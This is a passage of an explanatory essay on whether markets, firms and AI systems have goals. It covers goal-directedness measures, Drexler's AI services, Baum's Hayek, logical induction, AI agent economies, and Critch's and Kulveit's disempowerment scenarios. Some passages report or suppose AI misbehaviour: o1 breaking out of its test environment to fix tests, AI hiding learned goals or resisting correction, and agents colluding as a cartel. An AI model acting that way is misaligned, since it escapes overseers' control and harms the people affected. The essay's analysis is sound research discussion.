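Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in a description can affect whether their method finds agents. Their example is an AI system with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that advises it by predicting the reward for each action. In a detailed description these are two agents, because the actor only tries to follow the critic's advice and the critic only tries to predict accurately. In a coarser description, the system is one agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate, so someone who thinks markets have goals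 could likewise argue that the landlords are separate agents in a detailed description and the district is one agent in a coarser one.

### Measuring how goal-directed a market is

We can compare the two descriptions of the district by asking which goal better predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea by comparing two predictions of what a system will do, one made by assuming it has a particular goal and the other made at random.

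The prediction based on a goal shouldn't assume that the system is perfect. For every level of success the system could achieve, the method therefore works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then uses whichever version fits the system best. The score is

average log probability given the goal − average log probability of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. With natural logarithms, its score for the goal of getting cheese is

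(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Scores add up over decisions, because each decision provides more evidence. MacDermott and colleagues found that an easier goal gives a lower score, since a system may achieve an easy goal by accident.

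Nobody can calculate such a score for San Francisco from the records alone, because the method requires researchers to try different behaviour in the same environment and see what happens. They can do this with a simulated mouse but not with a city. A made-up market shows what the score would measure.

Imagine ten landlords who own ten flats each. If all 100 flats have tenants, the rent is $2,000 a month, and every flat that stands empty raises the rent for the others by $30. Each landlord decides whether to fill all her flats or leave one empty. If all ten leave one empty, the rent is $2,300, and each landlord collects 9 × 2,300 = $20,700. If they all fill every flat, each collects only $20,000. But a landlord who fills her last flat while the other nine hold back collects

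10 × 2,270 = 22,700 dollars.

A landlord profits from filling the last flat whatever the other landlords do, so competing landlords fill all 100. A single agent maximising their total income would leave some flats empty, as a cartel would. The district therefore isn't pursuing total profit, even though its response when the law made condos more profitable would have suggested that it was.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however, gives this market the highest possible score for total rent. Filling every flat produces the lowest total the landlords could reach, and the measure gives a system the same score for minimising something as for maximising it. The ten decisions score 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance. Total rent would then score −6.9, but the opposite goal, keeping total rent low, would score +6.9,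 so an observer might conclude that the market's goal is low rent.

We can test this conclusion by changing the consequences of the landlords' actions. Suppose the city pays $2,500 a month to any landlord who leaves a flat empty. Each of the ten landlords now leaves one flat empty, and total rent rises from $200,000 to $207,000. A market that wanted low rents would have ignored the payment, because empty flats raise rents just as much as before. Each landlord's desire for money explains her behaviour in both situations, while the market's supposed desire for cheap housing fits only the first.

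This is an example of a limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Their score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under existing conditions, and they suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. They also warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we choose. If we have enough freedom in choosing them, any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does.

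### Redirecting a market

Markets, like people but unlike rivers, are easy to point at a new target. In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter calls this "retargetability". If a person acquires new tastes, she uses the same abilities to get different things. Evolution also changes direction when the environment starts to favor different animals. But water only runs downhill, and it is hard to imagine giving it another target.

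The commenter admitted that there are borderline cases. If iron balls roll on a table with magnets underneath, we can choose where they end up by moving the magnets, and he might agree to call this an optimisation process. Another participant objected that retargetability sounded like a requirement the commenter had invented, and asked for a source. Flint later included retargetability as one of the ways optimizing systems differ. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it take a vase to a different place, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves requires altering the genetic code in all its cells. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

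A market is easy to redirect by this standard. If a government taxes sugar, drinks companies change their recipes, shops change what they stock, and some farmers switch to other crops. The government only has to change one number, without telling anybody what to do. In San Francisco, removing one exemption shifted small buildings from renting towards owner-occupation.

But a tax doesn't change anyone's tastes. The drinks company still wants profit after the tax, just as the mouse still wants cheese after the experimenters change the ice. If millions of people stopped liking sweet drinks, that would be closer to a change in tastes, and the market would follow them. But this is more like altering every cell of a tree than changing a robot's instructions.

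Retargetability also doesn't show that a system has a goal. The balls go wherever the magnets send them, but they don't take another route if something blocks them. Even if a market is easy to redirect, it may be hard to get the intended result. Supporters of rent control wanted to protect tenants, and it did protect many who already had a flat, but the market's response left fewer flats for later tenants to rent.

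### Where the system ends

Some of these verdicts change when we include more in the system. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Flint's test also requires a larger system than the thermostat, because only the thermostat, heater and room together return to 20 degrees.

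A market and the people who make its rules can together form a goal-directed system. After 1979, businesses increasingly bought small buildings in San Francisco and sold a small share to somebody who lived there, to keep the rent control exemption for owner-occupiers. Supporters of removing the exemption cited this practice before the 1994 vote. The voters noticed that the rules weren't having the intended effect, and changed them. But the city's rent control laws then remained stable while landlords converted their buildings, perhaps because a state law limited what the city could do. So the larger system adapts only some of the time, and when it does, it is the voters and officials who compare the result with what they wanted.

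Whether a firm counts as goal-directed also depends on where we draw its boundary. A sales department that chases bonuses at the firm's expense isn't pursuing the firm's profit, but the whole firm may be if we include a board that corrects the department. The answer for a person depends less on where we draw the boundary, because she can usually notice for herself that a plan isn't working.

The table gives the most plausible verdict for each system. The entries for MacDermott and colleagues' measure are judgements, not calculated scores. An asterisk marks verdicts that depend strongly on where we draw the system's boundary or how much detail we include.

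| Test | Thermostat | Market | Firm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: do beliefs and desires improve prediction? | Hardly | Rarely, because the participants' goals predict more | Yes, if it settles its internal conflicts* | Yes |
| Flint: does it return to a small set of states? | Yes, together with the heater and room* | Often, if equilibrium counts as the target* | Often | Yes, for many tasks |
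| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No, but yes with its designers* | No, but sometimes with its rule-makers or in a coarse description* | Yes, if the board is included* | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict what it does? | Well, while the heater works normally | Sometimes well, but the goal may be one that nobody has* | Well, if it consistently pursues profit | Well, for the right choice of goal |
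| Retargetability: can a small change redirect it? | Yes, by turning the dial | Yes, through a tax or subsidy | Yes, through a new target from the board | Yes, through new tastes |

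## Whether superintelligence needs goals of its own

When San Francisco extended rent control, the landlords' goals explained what happened better than any goal of the market's own. Yet markets do things that no person could do. Together, these observations suggest an argument about superintelligence in general:

1. Markets perform some tasks far better than any person can.
2. A market as a whole has no goal.
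3. Therefore, a system can have superhuman capabilities without having a goal.

Farrell and his co-authors would reject premise 1 if it means that the market itself is intelligent, because they think people do the thinking. Buchanan would reject it because he saw no standard outside the trading itself for judging how well a market does anything. Wright and Land reject premise 2, since they believe capital pursues its own growth. Wentworth and Lorell's work casts doubt on premise 2 as well. If capable traders keep signing contracts until the group has a single ranking of outcomes, today's markets may lack such a ranking only because their traders aren't capable enough.

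Even if both premises are true, they show only that a system can be superhuman at *some* task without having a goal. A pocket calculator already shows this, since it is superhuman at long division and has no goals. The argument becomes interesting only if it covers nearly all domains, as superintelligence requires. But Premise 1 is then true only if markets deserve credit for the whole range of what people produce through them, from pencils to medicines, and that claim is much easier to attack.

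### Borrowed competence

The most serious objection is that a market's competence comes from people who do have goals. Suppose a chemist spends two years looking for a pencil lacquer that doesn't crack. When one recipe fails, she tries another, and when a supplier stops selling an ingredient, she looks for a substitute. The price of pencils gives her employer a reason to pay her, but the chemist does the goal-directed search.

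A defender can point to the auctions in which traders bidding at random achieved nearly all the possible gains. Those traders wanted nothing, so at least some of a market's competence comes from its rules. But the experimenters supplied the values and costs that a real market gets from people's wants. If everybody stopped wanting anything, they might still remember how to make pencils, but nobody would have a reason to buy one, and prices would no longer reflect what anyone needed.

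The argument from markets therefore shows at most that a superintelligent system needs no goal as a whole. It leaves open whether the system's parts need goals, since the people who make up a market have them.

Markets are still a good reason to doubt that a very capable system made of goal-directed parts must itself be one big agent. They also show that the parts' goals can be much smaller than what the parts achieve together. Hardly anyone who contributes to a pencil is trying to supply the world with pencils. The loggers want their wages, and the mill's managers want to fill the next order. Perhaps a superintelligence could also consist of parts that each pursue only a small, temporary goal.

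### Drexler's services

The main proposal of this kind is "comprehensive AI services", which the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service performs a task such as translating a document, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. Drexler contrasts his proposal with the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent improves itself and pursues goals in the wider world.

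The services become general because one of them develops new services. If a hospital wants software to plan its operating schedule, development services work out what the hospital needs, then design, train and test a planner, and improve it after the staff have used it. The finished planner doesn't have to include the machinery that produced it or expand its own abilities. An AGI, by contrast, would be a single system containing both the skills and the machinery for acquiring more. Drexler means "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something the services couldn't has to explain why.

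A translation service illustrates how a part can be very intelligent without having broad goals. Knowing more about medicine or law would improve its translations, but its task ends when it returns the translated text, and it gains nothing from extra money or from staying switched on. Drexler also thinks that pressure for efficiency keeps services narrow, because unneeded skills use computing power. He compares this to the way a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. The efficiency argument is convincing for translation, but less so for running a company, which can require almost any skill.

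Drexler argues that such services need not form an agent with a utility function. The usual conditions for rational choice are so easy to meet that a system meets them if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. So each service may have a utility function but no plans for the world. There is also no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one. Services may work against each other for the client's benefit, for example when one proposes a bridge design and another looks for faults in it.

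He also objects to treating many services as one agent, because a client can deal with one service or go to its competitor. This objection is less persuasive, since a customer can also choose which department of a firm to call, and the firm may still be an agent. The important difference is that a firm's departments answer to the same board, while competing services don't.

Drexler thinks biology encourages people to expect intelligence and goals to go together. An animal needs general life skills and must stay alive to use them, whereas people can start an AI system for one task and stop it afterwards. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) again traces our intuitions about intelligence to evolution, which produced every intelligence we had known.

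He claims that people have no compelling practical reason to build AGI agents, not that such agents are impossible. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.

### Whether unified agents would win

Critics reply that people do have such a reason, because a unified agent would outcompete a collection of services. One possible advantage is that it doesn't have to hand work over. Suppose a job has 40 steps. Specialised services get each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single general system gets it right 98 percent of the time. The specialists need 39 handovers, and 2 percent of these go wrong. The chances of finishing the job without an error are

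specialists: 0.99^40 × 0.98^39 = 30 percent

general system: 0.98^40 = 45 percent.

If only 0.5 percent of the handovers go wrong, the specialists succeed 55 percent of the time, which is more often than the alternative. So neither arrangement is better in principle, and which one works better may depend on the job.

AI companies have moved some way towards the general system since Drexler's report. They now train large models that can each translate, write programs and answer medical questions, whereas a reader of the report might have expected a separate model for each task. But a general system isn't necessarily goal-directed. A single model could carry out all 40 steps as separate requests and have no goal that lasts from one request to the next.

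Long projects provide a better argument for goals. Anyone who builds a fusion power plant will face problems that no plan could list, such as a cracked weld, a bankrupt supplier or a new safety rule. Whatever finishes the plant must keep finding new ways to reach the same result, which is what it means to be goal-directed. This is a strong reason to think something in the process must pursue a goal, but that goal can come from a client and expire when the plant opens. It can also be narrow, as with a chess program that searches hard for a winning move but does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer.

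*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as developers train AI to be more effective, it tends to become "more driven" and to behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that a model can work around obstacles nobody expected it to meet. However, o1's task was to finish the test, so the episode doesn't show that it had a goal beyond that.

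The same page says AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. Drexler's services could sell a bridge design to someone who wants a bridge, but someone who just wants to be richer might prefer an agent that looks for any way to make money without further instructions. That demand gives companies a reason to build agents with open-ended goals, even if such agents are no better at designing bridges.

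Human economies offer evidence for both sides. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market has costs, such as the time spent finding suppliers and negotiating with them. When those costs are high, a firm that plans the work itself can beat a chain of separate contractors, and firms do plan a large part of production. But no firm has taken over the whole economy, because large organisations have costs too. If AI is similar, competition would produce some large agents that buy many services from others. That would refute the idea that agents add nothing, but it wouldn't show that one of them must end up doing everything.

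In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different way to avoid goals, which is to build an AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It is only supposed to understand and predict, whereas Drexler's services can act within limits. It could also be a single system and doesn't need the competition between services that Drexler relies on.

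Whether a Scientist AI has goals depends on what we count as part of the system. Suppose a company asks it to predict which action would most increase profits, takes that action, reports the result and asks again. The AI still only answers questions, but the company and the AI together pursue profit, and would try something else if an action failed. A Scientist AI could therefore show that superhuman understanding doesn't require a goal, but superhuman achievement would still depend on someone or something that had one.

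### Baum's economy of simple programs

The computer scientist Eric Baum built a market that, unlike those discussed so far, did not depend on people's goals. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes this market, a program called Hayek in which many simple programs, or "agents", compete for the right to act.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain this type of algorithm in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025). Each agent has a rule that uses the current situation to choose an action and a bid, which can't exceed the money the agent has. The highest bidder pays the agent that acted before it, then takes its action and collects any reward that results. It recovers what it paid, or makes a profit, if the next agent pays enough for the new situation.

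Baum tested the program Hayek on puzzles where it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. Suppose finishing the stack earns a reward of 10 and three moves remain.

| Agent | Action | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves a red block out of the way | 3 | 6 from B | 3 |
| B | Picks up the green block underneath | 6 | 8 from C | 2 |
| C | Puts the green block on the new stack | 8 | 10 as a reward | 2 |

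Agent A's move earns no reward directly, but A makes a profit because the move leaves the blocks in a position that is worth more to B. If a fourth agent bids 9 in C's place but drops the green block on the wrong stack, it pays B 9 and earns nothing. If it keeps doing this, it will run out of money and stop winning auctions. Another agent that can place the block correctly can outbid C by offering 9, and B will earn more. Competition therefore pushes bids towards what each position is worth.

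New agents could enter Hayek's market only if they had a higher expected payoff than their direct competitors. The program improved as useful agents accumulated, poor ones disappeared and its price estimates became more accurate. Baum reported in 1996 that it solved far more complex block puzzles than any earlier learning algorithm. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reported that it had learned to solve arbitrary puzzles of this kind efficiently, given simple features and some rewards along the way.

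Baum wrote that the market gives each agent "the motivation of improving performance of the whole system", but the agents are fixed rules and don't need desires for this to work. Rules that lose money lose influence, much like the firms in Alchian's account. Baum's Hayek program therefore partly answers the objection about borrowed competence, because it shows that a market can solve planning problems even if none of its agents want anything. But block puzzles are a very small domain, and the result doesn't show that fixed rules could invent a lacquer.

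Hayek is also less free of goals than an ordinary market. If Baum had rewarded it for taking stacks apart, different agents would have grown rich and the program would have learned to take stacks apart. The experimenter sets the goal by choosing what to reward, and the whole system, including its training, adapts its behaviour to achieve it. Hayek therefore has a goal as a whole, though its agents have none, whereas an ordinary market has goals only in its parts. Neither is an example of broad capability with no goals anywhere.

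The difference arises because all the money in Hayek comes from a single reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention a 2020 proof by Michael Chang and colleagues that this kind of market can have an equilibrium in which it follows the best policy for the whole task. Chang's version auctions the right to act and charges the winner only the second-highest bid, which removes the usual reason to bid less than that right is worth. Alice and Bob's vegetable market has no single objective, because they want different things.

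### What later work adds

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend Baum's idea to a "wide" market. In Baum's system, Hayek, each winning agent briefly controls everything, so it has to judge what the whole situation is worth. In a wide market, agents buy separate goods, so one might buy iron ore and sell steel without having to value the rest of the world. Many agents can then work at the same time, as they do in a real economy.

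They also prove that a market can reproduce the calculations of a standard type of neural network. In the proof, only agents whose actions match the network's layers get money, so those agents always win and carry out the same calculations in the same order. The network's skill is already present in the choice of which agents get money, so the proof shows that the market framework is very flexible, but not that neural networks contain traders.

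Their paper reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that searching blindly through many simple agents is less efficient than ordinary neural network training. They suggest using language models as the agents. Each model would bid for the right to add a step to a chain of reasoning, and human feedback on the final answer would determine the reward.

In another variation, several "consumers" bid for the outcomes they like, and their bids replace the single reward. This could help a system serve people who disagree, but its apparent ranking of outcomes would depend on how much money each consumer had, as in the vegetable market.

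### Betting on mathematics

Baum's agents bid for the right to act. *Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, uses a market only to form beliefs. It deals with mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet. For example, a distant digit of pi has a fixed value, but until somebody calculates it, a sensible person would give it a 10 percent chance of being a 7.

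The method runs a prediction market in such statements, with computer programs as the traders, and uses the prices as probabilities. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" sell for 15 cents. A simple program can sell one share for each of 10,000 distant digits and collect $1,500. About a tenth of those digits will be 7s, so it pays out about $1,000 and keeps about $500. The method must set prices that leave no such opportunity in the long run, so here they must end up close to 10 cents.

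It does this by adding more trading programs over time and limiting how much each can lose. At every stage, it looks for prices at which the programs' combined bets could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The main result is that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe results of this kind as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis. In the terms used for share prices, a logical inductor is epistemically efficient in the long run, at least against observers with limited time to calculate.

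A logical inductor doesn't set its prices to make anything happen, so it is a better example than Hayek's market of a system that has no goal as a whole. It is less clear whether its parts have goals, because the possible traders include every program that runs fast enough, and some of those may well plan ahead. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a market could in principle form excellent beliefs without pursuing anything. This supports the idea behind Scientist AI more than it supports Drexler's services.

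Such beliefs are not enough to make decisions. One proposal, the "boundedly rational inductive agent" of Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. Success depends on a reward, as in Baum's program, so somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Economies of AI agents

Language models have made it practical for AI agents to trade with one another in markets on behalf of real people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies such economies by whether they were designed deliberately and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. A laboratory simulation, for example, is designed deliberately and has almost no effect on the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that by default an agent economy will emerge unplanned, with few barriers between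 it and the human economy.

In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares most about being near the beach, and the other wants good public transport. The assistants can bargain, and the one that gives way receives a payment it can later spend on something its user wants more. Each assistant gets its goal from its user, but the two have no shared ranking of holidays, so this economy resembles an ordinary market.

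But it may distribute influence differently. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People's influence would then depend on the quality of their assistants as well as on their wealth.

Intelligent traders don't necessarily make these markets efficient either. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The consumers and businesses were made up, so the researchers could measure how much consumers gained. The best models came close to the ideal result only when the search worked perfectly, and they did worse as the market grew. They also tended strongly to accept the first offer, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by offering something better. The agents had to compare offers themselves and often didn't,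 whereas in Gode and Sunder's auctions the bids were compared by rule and even random traders did well.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. For example, one agent might divide up the work on a financial report. A second would find news and company filings, a third would extract the figures, and a fourth would write code to analyse trends. The first would then combine the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

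They think cost favours this arrangement, because most tasks don't justify paying for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. They describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, much as Drexler imagined. Such an AGI may be hard to notice, since no single system would suddenly pass a test. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether groups of agents regularly solve problems that none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects.

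The financial report, however, is a poor example of a capable system without a goal. The agent that divides up the work aims to produce the report, and can presumably send a task back or reassign it. The group works like a small firm. Tomašev and colleagues come closer to the argument from markets when they suggest that general intelligence could emerge without a central coordinator, as agents buy skills from one another. This is a conjecture about future networks, so it isn't yet evidence that broad capability needs no central goal.

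*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes monitoring methods that could detect AGI in an economy of agents, whether in a single system or spread across many. It points out that even a single AGI might have to deal with less capable agents, institutions and people.

### Whether the agents would merge

An economy of AI agents might come to act like a single agent. Soares argued that capable traders would sign contracts until they acted as if they had a single utility function. Several of the obstacles that stop people from doing this may be smaller for AI.

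Software could make negotiation so cheap that many contracts that now cost people too much to negotiate would be worth signing. Even if each of 1,000 agents negotiated with every other agent, at 5 cents per negotiation, the total cost would be only about $25 per agent.

Agents might also disagree less about the facts. Conflicting weather forecasts could keep Alice and Bob from insuring each other, but two copies of the same AI model with the same data would probably give the same forecast.

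Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, and that a single coordinator could in principle deal directly with every agent. A human manager can't do that with thousands of staff, so large firms need many layers of management. If the difficulty of coordinating staff limits the size of firms, AI organisations could grow much larger than human ones before becoming inefficient.

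But making contracts easier doesn't remove conflicts over how to divide the gains. Two assistants may agree on the weather forecast and still compete for the better room because they work for different people. Their owners can also limit what they may agree to, and governments can ban some agreements. For example, AI agents that set rents for the ten competing landlords might easily reach a binding agreement to keep some flats empty, and the group would then pursue higher total rent, as a cartel does. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

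Soares's argument also depends on how the agents are designed. It applies to agents that can bargain for themselves, such as personal assistants, and much less to the bounded services in Drexler's proposal. Drexler points out that a fixed function can't negotiate or change its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. For example, a service that only translates text can't sign a contract, however much a group might gain from it.

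Even agents that sign many contracts may not become one agent. After Alice and Bob agreed to share their wealth, their market fitted a single ranking, but each still managed a separate farm. If a disease killed the peppers and their contract didn't mention it, nobody would be responsible for finding a new plan for both farms. A single goal-directed agent would need a way to notice that the old plan had failed and choose another, as a board can do for a firm.

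Partial mergers therefore seem more likely than a single agent that absorbs everyone, at least while agents work for different owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for small groups of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information and form lasting "intelligence cores". Like a firm today, such a group could become an agent inside a market that still had no goal. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an open problem which forms of organisation will arise and how far market rules can influence the result.

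## Whether life with markets shows that superintelligence is safe

People have lived with markets for centuries, and markets do things that no person could. The LessWrong post *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* uses this record to question arguments that AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The post lists four reasons for fearing AI: it is superintelligent, it may improve itself exponentially, it is hard to align with what people want, and it is a black box whose workings nobody can follow. Markets have all four properties too, and humanity is still here, so the post concludes that these properties aren't sufficient to make something an existential risk.

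The logic is sound, since one harmless thing with all four properties would be enough to prove that those properties don't guarantee harm. But this conclusion is much weaker than the post's title. Some white, gilled mushrooms that grow in woods are not poisonous, but it would still be a mistake to eat every mushroom that fits that description.

### What the four properties mean

The argument also requires each property to mean the same thing for a market as for an AI system, but "superintelligent" doesn't. The post's loose definition is much weaker than what people who fear superintelligence have in mind, which is a system that could also out-plan and out-argue them.

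The post cites exponential growth in world output as evidence that markets improve themselves. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, which leaves people a lot of time to adjust. An AI system that could do AI research might improve much faster, but this isn't certain. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that technology already helps to improve technology without causing an explosion. Anyone who predicts an explosion from AI needs evidence that the feedback is fast.

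Markets are hard to align in the sense that they often produce results people dislike. The post mentions pollution, monopolies and sellers who know more than buyers. If a government taxes the dye works for polluting the river, its owner may lobby against the tax, but the market as a whole doesn't resist. The worry about AI is that a system might learn a goal its developers didn't intend, and then hide that goal from them or stop them from correcting it.

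The post's example of a black box is Read's pencil, but somebody understands each step in making one, and a patient investigator could visit the graphite mine and the sawmill and ask. The developers of a large neural network, by contrast, can inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. If markets had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, people would still have had an 82 percent chance of surviving 200 years with them. Most people would consider that risk unacceptable, yet the history books would probably look the same as if markets were safe, because nobody would be left to write them if humanity had been destroyed.

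### Companies and governments as precedents

The four properties don't include having goals, which is central to many arguments about AI risk. If markets are harmless, that may be because they don't have goals. Grace's version of the comparison avoids this problem by using companies instead of markets.

Grace takes a standard argument for AI risk and replaces the AI systems with corporations. In this version, corporations are likely to be goal-directed. It is hard to give them goals that match what people value, and a company that pursues only revenue might do well for a time before becoming powerful enough to do serious damage. Corporations are also more capable than individuals, so they should gradually accumulate power until they control the future. She thinks this points to real problems with corporations, but not ones that people generally consider a threat to human survival.

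She expects the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI should then include these conditions. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the same objection, and adds that we need an explanation of why corporations aren't an existential risk.

Arbital offers an explanation by comparing companies with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips. A company depends on its staff, and even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to be turned into paperclips. Its managers also have personal reasons to obey the law. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, but much of the benefit would go to others. Every company also has to deal with governments,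 trading partners and other companies whose people think as fast as its own.

An AI might not have these limits. A company that needs more programmers has to find them, train them and keep them working together, but an AI could run more copies of itself with the same goals. It could also think faster. If one AI project were two months ahead of its nearest rival and its system thought 100 times as fast as a person, the system could do almost 17 years' worth of thinking before the rival caught up.

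Arbital calls it a fallacy, "precedented therefore harmless", to infer that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations. People had centuries of experience with gunpowder before 1945, but they could learn little from it about living with nuclear weapons. The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that values only making paperclips, is an extreme case by design. Comparing it with a company shows that a superintelligence could be much more dangerous than a company, but doesn't show that anybody will build one like this.

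Some people argue instead that corporations are the real danger, so we should stop worrying about AI. Arbital objects that this changes the subject unless they have already argued that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Corporations and AI could both be dangerous, and the two dangers may even be connected, because companies build AI and use it to compete.

Companies may be the wrong precedent. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. Some companies might have built their own arsenals if governments had let them. The record of companies therefore partly reflects supervision by stronger governments, and nobody knows what could supervise a superintelligence.

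### How an economy without a goal could do harm

These replies focus on a single AI with dangerous goals. The AI researcher Andrew Critch was more concerned that an entire economy could destroy humanity without anyone in particular being responsible. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step.

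His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead the way at different times. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one person to stay behind.

Critch's main story is about a "production web". Technology companies develop software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with each other, and robots replace their remaining workers, who receive generous payoffs. Eventually these firms can operate without input from the rest of the economy.

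At first, people get a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are harming anyone. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies do, and the companies' boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or merely keeping it happy. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

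Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to avoid being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries have to relax their rules. Every version ends the same way because each has the same competitive pressure to produce more. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explained that roles and market structure matter more in such processes than what particular firms do.

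If one company switched off its software, a competitor would probably take its customers. Critch therefore thinks that making each AI system care about human survival is valuable but may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He compares this pressure to a control loop but advises against treating the process as an agent.

A simple auction shows how trade could harm people even if nobody wished them any harm. Suppose an island's government rents out 100 acres of farmland each year, and the islanders need 20 acres to feed themselves. They have $5 million and spend all of it on land. Automated firms have $95 million and spend half of it on land for power stations. If everyone pays the same price per acre, the islanders get

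100 × 5 ÷ (5 + 47.5) = 9.5 acres.

That is less than half of what they need. The result can still be Pareto-optimal, because giving the islanders more land would leave the firms with less.

The same example shows how easily a government could prevent the disaster. If it gave the islanders 12 percent of the proceeds, they could rent just over 20 acres. So the danger depends on why people would have so little money and why their government wouldn't help them.

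One reviewer called Critch's post among the most important ever written on the subject, but thought its stories assume that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient methods. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Another reviewer thought the biggest dangers do come from AI systems with goals, and that the post distracts from them.

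Critch's companies do have goals. He says one could loosely describe each as maximising production, and that their true objectives come from a training process nobody fully understands. A company that really served its shareholders would want them to have oxygen, but together the companies could still use it up, much as the fish farms spoiled their lake.

### What happens when the economy no longer needs people

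*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people's share of money and influence might shrink. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without people taking part. A factory owner who needs a thousand workers has to pay them enough to turn up, whether or not he cares about them. The workers then spend their wages, which gives other firms a reason to make what the workers want.

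If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the owner no longer needs the workers, who may lose their wages, their influence as consumers, and the power to strike. AI systems would also make more of firms' decisions about what to buy and build, so a growing part of the economy could consist of machines producing for other machines.

States could change in a similar way. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if most tax revenue comes from automated companies and machines do the fighting. In culture, ideas have had to spread through people, so a movement that made all its followers unable to work or raise children would tend to die out. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas without depending on healthy followers.

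Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written articles could persuade voters that handing over more decisions is progress. People could therefore lose control permanently without any AI trying to seize power.

People have survived with markets for centuries, but markets needed human labour that whole time. If AI removes that need, we can no longer infer much from that record about what to expect. This answers the LessWrong post better than any of the differences between its four properties.

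But this is still a forecast. Earlier machines also replaced many kinds of work, and people found other jobs. The argument holds only if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything somebody would pay for, leaving no other jobs to find.

### Owners, voters and governments

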